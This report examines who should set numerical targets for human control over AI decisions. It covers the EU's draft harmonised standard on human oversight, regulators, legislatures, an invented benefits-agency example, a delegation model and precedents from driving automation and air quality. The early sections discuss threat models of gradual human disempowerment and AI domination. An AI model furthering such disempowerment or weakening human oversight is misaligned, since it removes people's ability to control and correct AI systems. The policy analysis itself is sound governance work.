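# Expert bodies, legislatures and citizens' assemblies as setters of targets for human control over AI

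## What is a human-control target, and what must be decided to set one?

A human-control target is a stated level of influence that people should keep over a set of decisions as AI takes on more of the work. It could be small, such as a rule that people must personally decide one in five disputed insurance claims, or large, such as a national commitment to keep judges, not software, in charge of a given share of court rulings. Either counts as a target only if somebody chose the number because they judged it right, not because it was usual in the past. Standards bodies, regulators, legislatures and citizens' assemblies could all set such targets, in very different ways. Few exist yet, so most of the evidence on who would set them well is indirect, drawn from AI rules that come close to being targets, public deliberations on AI, and targets in climate, health and embryo-research policy.

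The main argument for such targets comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that need fades, and votes and purchases lose much of their force. Firms and states that keep people involved fall behind those that do not, and losing influence in the economy makes it easier to lose influence in politics. In their account, this can end in a lasting loss of human influence over all three systems even if no AI rebels, which is what they mean by gradual disempowerment. The argument is theoretical, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects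 that gradual scenarios give too little detail about the social domains they bring in. But people can want a target without accepting the whole argument. Someone who cannot get a human to review a refused benefit, for example, has a similar complaint on a smaller scale.

### Why the past cannot supply the number

An indicator is the quantity measured to see whether a target is met. A historical baseline is the level of human influence at some past date, used for comparison. For example, Kulveit and colleagues cite labour's share of US national income, which has been about 60% for over a century. That share is the indicator and 60% is the baseline. A law that committed the government to keep the share above 50% would contain a target. The historical data can't determine whether the target should be 50%, 60% or some other figure.

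Part of the problem is that people mostly did not choose past levels of human influence. Clerks, for example, decided every case because no machine could. The past also includes much influence that few people want back. English landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, and a chart of their decline would look like disempowerment, but that would not mean anyone should restore their power. Bales similarly argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is not the same sort of event as the loss of democratic control.

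Setting a target also requires choosing a date or other baseline for comparison. AI developers already face a similar choice when they judge a new model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to some baseline. The result depends on which baseline they choose, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they use different ones, including human performance.

Baselines are still useful because they show which way influence is moving and how fast. The best argument for basing targets more on facts is that there may be a tipping point, a level of influence below which people could no longer regain what they had lost. If researchers found one, it would be a very strong reason to set a target above it. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such thresholds as an open research question, and they note that there are few external reference points for measuring how well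 whole societies serve human interests. Even if the tipping point were known, someone would have to decide how far above it to set the target.

### Has any government adopted one?

As of December 2026, no government is known to have adopted a society-wide human-control target, though one agency's rules might contain a narrow target that few people have noticed.

Governments have set numerical targets for AI adoption. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that within two years it would move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which carries out chains of actions without a person directing each step. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. The 50% is a goal for AI use and sets no minimum share for people to keep. China's AI Plus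 policy of 2025, in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% "penetration" by 2027. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney points out that there is no guidance on how anyone will measure penetration, so China has set the level of its target before defining the indicator.

The nearest existing rules on the human side have the opposite gap. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't set a number for it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find the same gap in AI risk law generally: neither the AI Act, nor the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, nor the Council of Europe's AI convention puts a figure on acceptable risk.

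### The four decisions

Setting a human-control target means choosing which decisions it covers, what to measure, what level to require, and what happens when the level is breached or comes up for review. Each choice involves both questions of fact and value judgements, though in different proportions.

Coverage is probably the most political of the four. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who holds it and at what level. On this account, people can lose control at a low level while keeping it higher up. A ministry could let software make every individual benefit decision and still control the rules on who qualifies, or it could keep hundreds of clerks working on individual cases while software drafted the rules. Researchers can find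 out which decisions AI now makes or shapes and what depends on them, but they cannot find out in the same way which decisions matter most, or whether the influence worth protecting belongs to the official, the claimant or the voter. Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment that would each call for different coverage: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the means to build a good life; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its say over the direction of civilisation. He mostly leaves aside how bad each one is, but whoever sets a target has to judge that.

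Measurement is more a task for experts, but human influence has no natural unit. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare the growth of AI capability with society's capacity to control it, and concede that neither has an agreed scalar measure. One narrower indicator is the Human Agency Scale, from *Future of Work with AI Agents* by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025). It runs from H1, where an AI agent handles a task alone, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. The researchers asked 1,500 US workers and 52 AI experts to place 844 work tasks on the scale. On 47.5% of the tasks, the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) has since applied the scale to 250,000 conversations with AI.

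Neither study sets a target, and the survey shows how easily a measurement can mix fact and value. The workers' "desired" level came from a question about how much collaboration they would need to complete the task effectively. Their answers are closer to predictions about performance than to views on how much say people ought to have.

An indicator can also be met when people have no real influence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) observes that a person may formally be part of a decision but do little more than rubber-stamp the machine's output. A count of human signatures would not detect this. Experts can test whether a count tracks real influence once someone has specified which kind of influence to track.

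The level is the part of a target that most obviously requires a value judgement. Levy and Perl propose separating that judgement entirely from the engineering. A public authority would first fix an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, over which it must hold. Engineers would then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was no higher than δ. Aviation already works this way, with safety-critical functions such as flight control allowed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing cannot determine what δ should be. The European Commission likewise called the acceptable level of risk "a political responsibility" when it presented its policy on the precautionary principle in 2000.

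Setting a target for human control is harder in one respect than setting one for flight safety, because people can dispute whether more human involvement is better. Shao and colleagues stress that higher levels on their scale are "not inherently better", and a person who re-decides a case can introduce a mistake as well as remove one. In flight safety, everybody agrees that fewer crashes are better, and the argument is only about cost.

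The last decision is what happens when the target is breached or comes up for review. A breach might bring a public warning, a fine, or a halt to further automation. A review trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that obliges a body to reconsider the target, such as a new model or a jump in the error rate. Whether a remedy would work is a factual question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey of AI experts in which almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a frontier model's development or deployment as soon as it crossed a risk threshold. Whether a halt would be worth the benefits lost is a separate question. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

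### An invented example: the benefits agency

In this invented example, a benefits agency uses software to assess claims and issues 100,000 refusals a year. Its target is for officials to fully re-decide 20% of them, which means reading the file and reaching a decision before seeing the software's answer. The order matters because people lean on a machine's answer once they have seen it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a score and decided no more accurately with it than without it, and it recommends getting an independent judgement first.

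The target means 20,000 cases a year. At 30 minutes each, they take 10,000 hours, which is the work of about six full-time staff at roughly 1,650 hours each.

Suppose that 5% of the refusals are wrong, that the agency picks cases for review at random, and that officials catch four in five of the wrong refusals they review. Then 1,000 of the 20,000 reviewed cases are wrong and the officials correct 800 of them, which takes 12.5 hours of review per correction. Another 4,200 wrong refusals remain uncorrected. If the agency doubled the target to 40%, it would need about twelve staff and would correct 1,600. Experts can produce all of these estimates, and with real data they could do so rather well.

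They cannot supply a reason to stop at 20%. With random selection, each correction takes 12.5 hours of review whatever share of cases officials check, so no share stands out as the place to stop. If the agency sent officials the most doubtful cases first, each extra hour would correct fewer errors as the share rose, and an economist could look for the point where one more hour of review costs more than it saves. But that calculation requires putting a price on a wrongly refused claimant's missed rent, which is also a value judgement.

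The right target also depends on its purpose. If the agency only wants to know how often officials would overturn the software, reviewing 20% of cases is far too much, since a random sample of under 2,000 would give the rate to within about one percentage point. But 20% is far too little if the purpose is to give refused claimants the human decision they deserve. Suppose that ten years earlier officials decided all the cases by hand, which at the same pace took about thirty staff for the refusals alone. That baseline does not help set the target, because officials worked that way for lack of software.

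| Decision | In the invented example | Matter of fact | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Refusals only, not awards | How often the software errs in each direction | Whether a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong payment |
| Measure | Share of refusals that an official re-decides before seeing the software's answer | Whether officials who work this way reach a view of their own | Whether independent judgement is the kind of influence to protect |
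| Level | 20% | Errors caught and hours spent at each level | How much error and how much cost to accept |
| Breach and review | Automatic refusals stop if the share drops below 20%; new software triggers a review | How quickly staff could take over; whether the new software errs more | Whether claimants should wait longer so that a person can decide |

### Who could decide, and how to compare them

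Two kinds of expert body, standards bodies and regulators, can set a target. Their authority rests on specialist knowledge. Standards bodies write technical specifications by committee. When they do so at the European Commission's request, the result can become a harmonised standard, and firms that follow it are presumed to comply with EU law. Regulators are public agencies that apply the law and fill in its details under powers a legislature has given them. A legislature can also set a target itself, in statute. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers choose them by sortition, a lottery usually adjusted so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region. Much depends on the assembly's mandate, meaning the question it receives and what the commissioning body promises to do with the answer.

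These bodies need not all do the same job. Goal-setting means choosing the level to aim for, such as the 20%, and instrument-setting means choosing how to reach it, including how to pick the cases and train the officials. A body can be good at one of these jobs and still be the wrong body to do the other.

One test of a route is its legitimacy, meaning whether people who live under a target have good reason to accept it, including those who wanted a different one. Political scientists split legitimacy into input legitimacy, which depends on who had a say, throughput legitimacy, which depends on how fairly the process ran, and output legitimacy, which depends on how well the result works. If the agency's own statisticians set a target in private, it might help catch many wrong refusals but still lack input and throughput legitimacy.

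Resistance to capture, the steady bending of public rules towards the interests of the industry they govern, also matters. The company that sells the agency its software would gain from a lower percentage, but it might gain as much from a looser meaning of "fully re-decided", and far fewer people would notice. Experts on AI risk are wary of leaving such choices to industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of them agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. This finding leaves open which third party should do so and how it would stay independent.

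The remaining test is revisability, a body's ability to change a target when AI or the evidence changes. Speed is only part of this, because a body that can lower a target quickly can do so for a good reason or a bad one. For example, the agency would have a reason to reconsider the 20% target if the software's error rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, but not if officials were merely behind with their work.

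## How do standards bodies decide what human oversight requires?

In the EU, private standards bodies are writing the detailed rules on human oversight of AI. A harmonised standard, now in draft as prEN 18229-3:2026, will set out what firms have to build to meet Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The draft is similar to a target for human control, though not one itself, so it is useful indirect evidence of how a standards body would set one.

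### From the Commission's request to a vote

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, are responsible for the work. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. The process starts when the European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request, which they can refuse.

The current request to the standards bodies, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one from 2023. It covers ten subjects and has two sentences on human oversight. CEN and CENELEC must write specifications for human oversight that cover every element of Article 14. In the longer section on accuracy, the Commission asks for "an appropriate level of accuracy" and, where justified, for metrics to measure it against "suitably defined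 levels", but it requests no comparable level or metrics for oversight. According to an earlier passage in the same annex, the section on human oversight sets specific requirements for particular sectors or uses, but that section contains none. The Commission therefore did not ask the standards bodies in this request to specify how much control people should keep.

Article 14 sets no general level of oversight either. It requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily), interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article contains one number, which the EU's legislators chose themselves. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm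 a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The standards are drafted by JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's guide to the process. A working group on "foundational and societal aspects" is responsible for human oversight. Much of its work is handling comments. An editor circulates a text, experts comment, the editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone unhappy with an answer can ask the group to reconsider.

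ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for the committee, describes one such round. The editor's revised text went out in December 2025, experts had until 4 January to request changes, and the group settled those requests in meetings on 7 and 9 January before sending the result to the Commission. At that point, one document covered human oversight, logging and transparency. By March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards body's catalogue, listed human oversight with transparency only. By August, human oversight had its own draft.

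Seven European Commission officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers and advisers, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They attend meetings, explain the law and warn the experts early if a text looks unlikely to pass the Commission's later review, but they don't vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft then in progress. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

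After the Commission has seen a draft, the national standards bodies publish it for public comment and then vote on it, a stage called the enquiry. DIN published the German edition of the human-oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, priced from €105.20, and the German comment period closed on 7 October. In Britain, BSI invited people to read its draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, and comment online.

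Anyone can comment on a draft, but only the national bodies vote. To pass, a draft needs enough support both by number of members and by their weight by population. Groups that organise across borders find the vote hard to influence. In slides from a January seminar, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the trade unions pointed out that they don't have 34 experts, one for each national member. They can also submit a formal opinion, a right they described as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

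National bodies sometimes vote a draft down. In January 2026 the committee's draft standard on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its compliance work, failed on both counts and drew 1,288 comments. The group scheduled a five-day meeting in London to deal with the requests for reconsideration. By the end of July the standard had been published as EN 18286, the first in support of the AI Act, as CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

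A draft standard that passes its enquiry vote normally goes to a second, formal vote, though CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that key AI standards could skip it. In mid-November 2026, DIN still listed the human-oversight standard as a draft.

### What the draft on human oversight contains

The draft covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for human oversight of AI systems" in every sector. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A company that sells benefits software would therefore be a more typical reader than the agency that buys it.

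Its core takes up about fourteen pages. Judging by DIN's published table of contents, a provider first identifies situations where something could go wrong and works out how much time a person would have to react. It then selects oversight measures and documents the choice. The measures fall into three categories: reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when the system raises an alert, and monitoring continuously. Other clauses deal with overloaded overseers and with cases where no person could intervene in time.

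The next part closely follows the wording of Article 14. Its clauses cover automation bias, interpreting outputs, and the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. A separate part covers remote biometric identification, including how to keep the people who check a match independent of each other.

The draft's headings all appear to concern procedure, and none mentions a minimum level of human involvement, such as a share of decisions that a person must review. A clause could still contain one, most likely in the clauses on the reaction timeframe or on "limitations on residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after the provider has taken its own measures. The most reasonable reading is that the draft specifies how to choose an amount of oversight and leaves the amount to the provider.

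That choice matters because the three categories leave people with very different amounts of influence. In the invented benefits agency, officials re-decide 20% of refusals before seeing the software's answer. A wrong refusal can usually be corrected weeks later, so a provider that reasons from reaction time could conclude that reviewing decisions afterwards is enough. That may well be enough for catching errors, but it would do nothing for a claimant who believes a person should have made the original decision. A standard organised around risk and reaction time can determine how quickly someone must be able to step in, but it isn't designed to settle whether the decision should belong to a person at all.

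### What the Commission checks and what citation changes

A published standard gains special legal force only after the Commission assesses it and then cites it by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission plans to have its own staff assess the AI standards, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC.

Two of the criteria are difficult to meet for human oversight. One is that a standard should avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. A standard for measuring electrical resistance can do this easily enough, but "effective" oversight has no agreed technical meaning, so any text specific enough to test has to interpret the word. A committee that tries to avoid interpreting the law will therefore tend to repeat it, and vice versa.

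The other criterion is that requirements should apply to the product's design and properties, not to a company's competence or resources. A standard could require the benefits software to hide its answer until the official has recorded a decision, since that is a property of the product. A requirement that the agency employ six officials for the reviews would be much harder to justify under this criterion. Yet the number of officials and the time they have per case largely determine whether anyone really decides the case afresh. The criterion pushes standards towards buttons and displays and away from staffing. It can't be absolute, because the quality-management standard is entirely about how a company organises itself, and the human-oversight draft has a clause on the competence of people who check biometric matches.

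If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites it, which gives systems built to the standard a presumption of conformity with the Act. An authority that thinks such a system breaks the law then has to prove it. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act, so firms can see how far the presumption extends. Firms may prove compliance in some other way, but this is usually riskier and more expensive.

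The quality-management standard has already gone through this last step. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The human-oversight standard would have to go through the same process.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard it finds deficient, and it can write its own "common specifications" to fill the gap. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any for AI but would reconsider if a finished standard fell short. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules on when it may use common specifications, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

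Elected politicians come in at the end, once the Commission has cited a standard. The European Parliament or any member state can then lodge a formal objection, arguing that the standard doesn't entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Parliament cannot amend the standard's text. It would also struggle to use an objection to demand more human control, because it would have to show that the standard falls short of Article 14, which mostly doesn't state how much control is enough.

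### Why a privately written text can count as EU law

A building dispute in Dublin settled the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The builder sued, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret a document that a private body had written.

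In 2016 the Court held that it did, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Court accepted that CEN was a private body, but reasoned that the Commission had requested the standard, the law set the requirements it had to serve, and publication of its reference in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. It also pointed to the Commission's monitoring of the process. This reasoning makes the Commission's role more important, since public control is a large part of what justifies giving a private text this status. The Commission accepts that the ruling requires "detailed monitoring" from it, and says it has since tightened its oversight.

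Standards bodies sell their texts and hold copyright in them, so people often had to pay to read rules that formed part of the law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety and on nickel in products. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In the second ruling, in March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people need to be able to know the law that applies to them.

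The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It adds that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On that reading, a citizen could obtain the final text on human oversight but not the records that show why the committee preferred one wording to another. Few people would mind this for a standard on the strength of steel, but it is more serious if the committee had to decide what people are owed, because others rely largely on the reasons for a value judgement to accept or contest it.

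### Are value judgements passing as engineering?

In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), a doctoral thesis at Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Gornet argues that many of the value judgements in European AI regulation are made "at the end of the line", in technical standards. Product-safety law has long left details to standards bodies, but the AI Act also expects standards to protect fundamental rights. Gornet argues that even definitions that look technical depend on values. Some draft standards discuss values openly. For example, an introductory passage in the Greek standards body ELOT's copy of the quality-management draft, *prEN 18286*, explains what fundamental rights are and how they protect human dignity.

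Gornet also finds that standards bodies often avoid hard choices out of caution, keeping their texts so general that the standards start to resemble the ethics charters that came before the law. This is compatible with the first complaint, because if a standard doesn't specify how much human review is enough, the provider has to decide, and a provider has less reason than a committee to explain its decision in public.

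The thesis's interviews with JTC 21 experts help to explain the caution. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Gornet concluded that the committee's "AI trustworthiness framework", the family of standards that includes human oversight, might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. The interviews are good evidence of how experts experienced the work, but weaker evidence of how the committee settled any particular clause.

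The human-oversight draft, which appeared more than a year later, only partly confirms the prediction. Several of its headings follow Article 14 almost item by item, but the reaction timeframe, the three categories of measure and the tests for automation bias go further than the Act. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE was more hopeful and expected the standard to provide structured methods for turning legal duties into engineering and governance measures. If the final text keeps the clauses that go further than the Act, both views will be partly right, since the standard could be precise about how to organise oversight and still leave open how much of it there should be.

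The Commission defended itself in its reply to the Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry after a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The inquiry ended in November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. The Commission says it is responsible for writing the request, monitoring the committee during drafting and deciding afterwards whether to cite the standard. But it describes standardisation as a private, market-driven activity that works by consensus, and says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. It also argues that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

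This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody checks the standards, and on most subjects it may be enough. It works less well for deciding how much human control to require. Suppose the committee wrote that reviewing 1% of a system's decisions after the fact counts as effective oversight. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but Article 14 gives no basis for choosing between 1% and 20%, so the Commission would be making a value judgement and calling it a legal assessment. If it cited the standard, the committee's judgement would stand. Either way, nobody would have openly treated the choice as political.

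The committee is not to blame for all of this. It received a two-sentence request and an article with hardly any numbers, and it has to write one text for hiring software, exam marking and border checks. No single percentage would suit them all. Gornet proposes refocusing standards on particular uses, where specific requirements become feasible, and the Commission's request does allow specifications for individual sectors. That would help with precision, and a narrower committee would have less excuse for leaving the level vague, but it would still face the question of who should choose that level.

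### A contrast: the levels of driving automation

The car industry produced a standard that is much more explicit about what people must do. SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers with many members from industry, published its levels of driving automation in 2014, in a document called J3016. There are six levels, and they divide the work of driving between a person and a system:

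| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Be ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing while those conditions hold |
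| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Governments then began using SAE's definitions. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had issued its own five-level scale in 2013, but replaced it with SAE's definitions in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes and used the SAE levels to define which vehicles the order covered. The California rules on testing self-driving cars that took effect in 2018 also used the SAE levels, applying to vehicles at Levels 3, 4 and 5.

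SAE presents its levels as technical descriptions, not legal requirements. It never said that cars should stay at Level 2 or that Level 4 was safe enough for public roads. In this report's terms, SAE supplied something close to an indicator, and public authorities decided what should follow from each level. By contrast, the JTC 21 draft would gain legal effect through citation, but it may not state a level of human involvement for a public authority to accept or reject.

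But even a purely descriptive scale can affect what the law covers. A car at Level 2 didn't need a testing permit under California's rules, because a human driver was supposed to be supervising it. In late 2020 Tesla told the state's motor vehicle department that its feature for driving on city streets was a Level 2 system. The department at first accepted this, then said in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. The dispute was over whether a driver's duty to watch the road was enough to keep the system within Level 2, as SAE's engineers had defined it.

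Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its own legal test instead of relying on the SAE levels. Part of the test is whether a person is monitoring the vehicle in order to intervene immediately. The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parliament chose that comparison, but engineers still have to work out how to measure it.

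## When should a target be left to a regulator?

A regulator usually knows more than a legislature and can act faster. Its staff can read error logs, test software and revise a rule in months, while a bill may take years to pass. These are good reasons to let a regulator work out how officials should review an AI system's decisions, but weaker reasons to let it decide how much human control there should be, because legislators could take the experts' advice and still make that choice themselves. The main argument for leaving that choice to a regulator is that politicians may fail to keep to a level of control they believe is right.

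### The commitment argument

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general case in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect them. But once the houses are up, even a well-meaning government will find it sensible to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway.

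Something similar could happen with human control. If a benefits agency expects ministers to relax a review target, it may let its experienced officials go in advance. Ministers would then have to relax the target, because nobody would be left to do the reviews.

Robert Barro and David Gordon analysed the case of inflation in 1983. A government can raise employment for a while with unexpected inflation, but people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule that is slow to change, such as a law that takes effect only after two years. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

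The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the argument to regulation. He argued that a government can use an ordinary agent who follows instructions if it wants expertise, but that for credibility it needs something closer to a trustee, whose preferences differ from the government's and whom it cannot easily overrule.

A small model shows how this could work for a human-control target. Let h be the level of human control, measured from 0 to 1, and let h* be the level that the public prefers in the long run. An office-holder near an election also counts a short-run cost of control, such as longer queues or complaints from firms. If g is the strength of that cost, the office-holder chooses h to minimise

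(h − h*)² + 2gh

The first part of the politician's loss, (h − h*)², grows as control h moves away from the level the public wants, h*. The second part, 2gh, grows with control itself. Setting the derivative, 2(h − h*) + 2g, to zero gives h = h* − g. With h* = 0.8 and g = 0.2, the politician chooses 0.6. An independent regulator that ignores g minimises only the first part and holds the level at 0.8. The model is simpler than the flood-plain and inflation cases because it captures only a politician's short-sightedness, and nobody in it acts on expectations.

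The result depends on g being a political temptation, such as the wish to announce shorter queues before an election. If the queues leave claimants unable to pay their rent, g is a real social cost, and the public's loss includes the second part too. The right level is then 0.6, and the regulator is wrong to hold 0.8. In either case, whoever picks the wrong level adds g², or 0.04, to the public's loss.

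In practice, most costs of control are probably part real and part temptation. Suppose that r is the real part of g. The best level is then h* − r, which the office-holder misses by g − r and the regulator by r. Delegation therefore helps only if less than half of g is real, which here means r below 0.1. A legislature could tell the regulator to count only the real costs. But somebody would have to decide which costs are real, and politicians who disagree about human control are likely to disagree about that too.

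The model also assumes that the regulator knows h* and wants to achieve it. Nobody has measured h* for benefit decisions, and a regulator that aimed for a different level would stick to it just as firmly.

The best evidence that independence works is indirect, because it comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries in 1993 and found lower average inflation where central banks were more independent, without clearly slower growth. Adam Posen objected that countries with a strong financial lobby against inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent bank. If he is right, an independent regulator would protect human control mainly in places where some powerful group already wanted to protect it.

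### Choosing the goal and choosing the instruments

In 1994, Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. Goal independence lets a bank choose its aims, such as the rate of inflation, while instrument independence lets it choose how to pursue them. They argued that central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence. Britain has worked this way since 1997. The government sets the inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Ministers can still change the target, but they must do so openly, which removes much of the temptation to depart from it just before an election.

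In the invented benefits agency, the legislature would likewise set the 20% target and let a regulator choose how to meet it. But this division is harder to maintain for human control than for inflation, because a regulator can change the level of control by changing how it is measured. Statisticians have established rules for compiling a price index, but there are no such rules for judging when an official has "fully re-decided" a case. If the regulator let officials see the software's answer first, the share of cases counted as re-decided would stay at 20% while the officials' real influence fell. Legislators who want to set the goal themselves therefore have to specify what kind of influence the 20% is meant to protect.

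### Tucker's conditions for delegating

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may hand a policy to officials whom voters cannot remove. The legislature must be able to specify the goal and oversee the agency that pursues it. Society's preferences must be reasonably stable, and there must be a real problem of commitment. People should have good grounds to expect the agency's instruments to work, and experts outside the agency should be able to judge its performance. The agency must not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and loses, and it must not materially shift political power. Tucker also sets requirements for the agency's design. For example, the law should set out its purpose, powers and procedures, the agency should publish the principles behind its decisions, and everyone should know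 in advance who decides in an emergency.

A narrow target could meet most of these conditions. Suppose a legislature wants pharmacists to check enough of an AI system's dosing decisions to keep serious errors below a stated rate. The goal is clear, hardly anyone disputes it, and outside researchers can see whether the checks work. A regulator could reasonably choose the share of decisions to check and change that share as the software improves.

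A national target for court rulings or government decisions would not meet the conditions for being left to a regulator. It has no agreed unit, and public preferences may shift quickly as people get used to AI. The condition on political power is even harder to meet, because such a target is meant to settle how much power people keep. Robert Dahl's objection to rule by experts, that knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule, is strongest here. Legislators can still ask experts to propose a level and keep the final vote themselves, as Britain does with its Climate Change Committee.

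The commitment problem is likely to be worst for the largest targets, where firms and ministers have the most to gain from less human control, but Tucker's conditions rule out leaving those targets to a regulator.

### Air quality: a number under a broad phrase

US air-quality law gives an agency much more freedom to set the level of a target than Debelle and Fischer would allow, and it is a useful precedent because it has run for over fifty years. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the agency chooses the numbers. It set the annual limit for fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

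The Act also requires the EPA to review each limit at least every five years, though the EPA has often been late. The agency must also explain any important departure from the advice of a committee of seven outside scientists.

In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*. The Court held that "requisite" was definite enough to guide the agency, and that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets a limit. In the model's terms, Congress ordered the agency to ignore g, whether it was temptation or a real cost. States can consider costs later, when they decide how to meet the limits.

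Scientific evidence narrows the range of reasonable limits on fine particles but doesn't determine the exact number, partly because researchers have found no level that is clearly harmless. In 2022 all the members of the EPA's scientific advisory committee agreed that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre was too high. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. The head of the EPA chose 9 and had to defend it as a judgement about how much protection is enough.

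How a target is measured matters as much as the number. Compliance with the ozone limit depends on the fourth-highest daily reading of each year, averaged over three years, so the three worst days of every year don't count. The headline figure doesn't show this. A human-control target could have a similar hidden allowance in its definition of a reviewed case.

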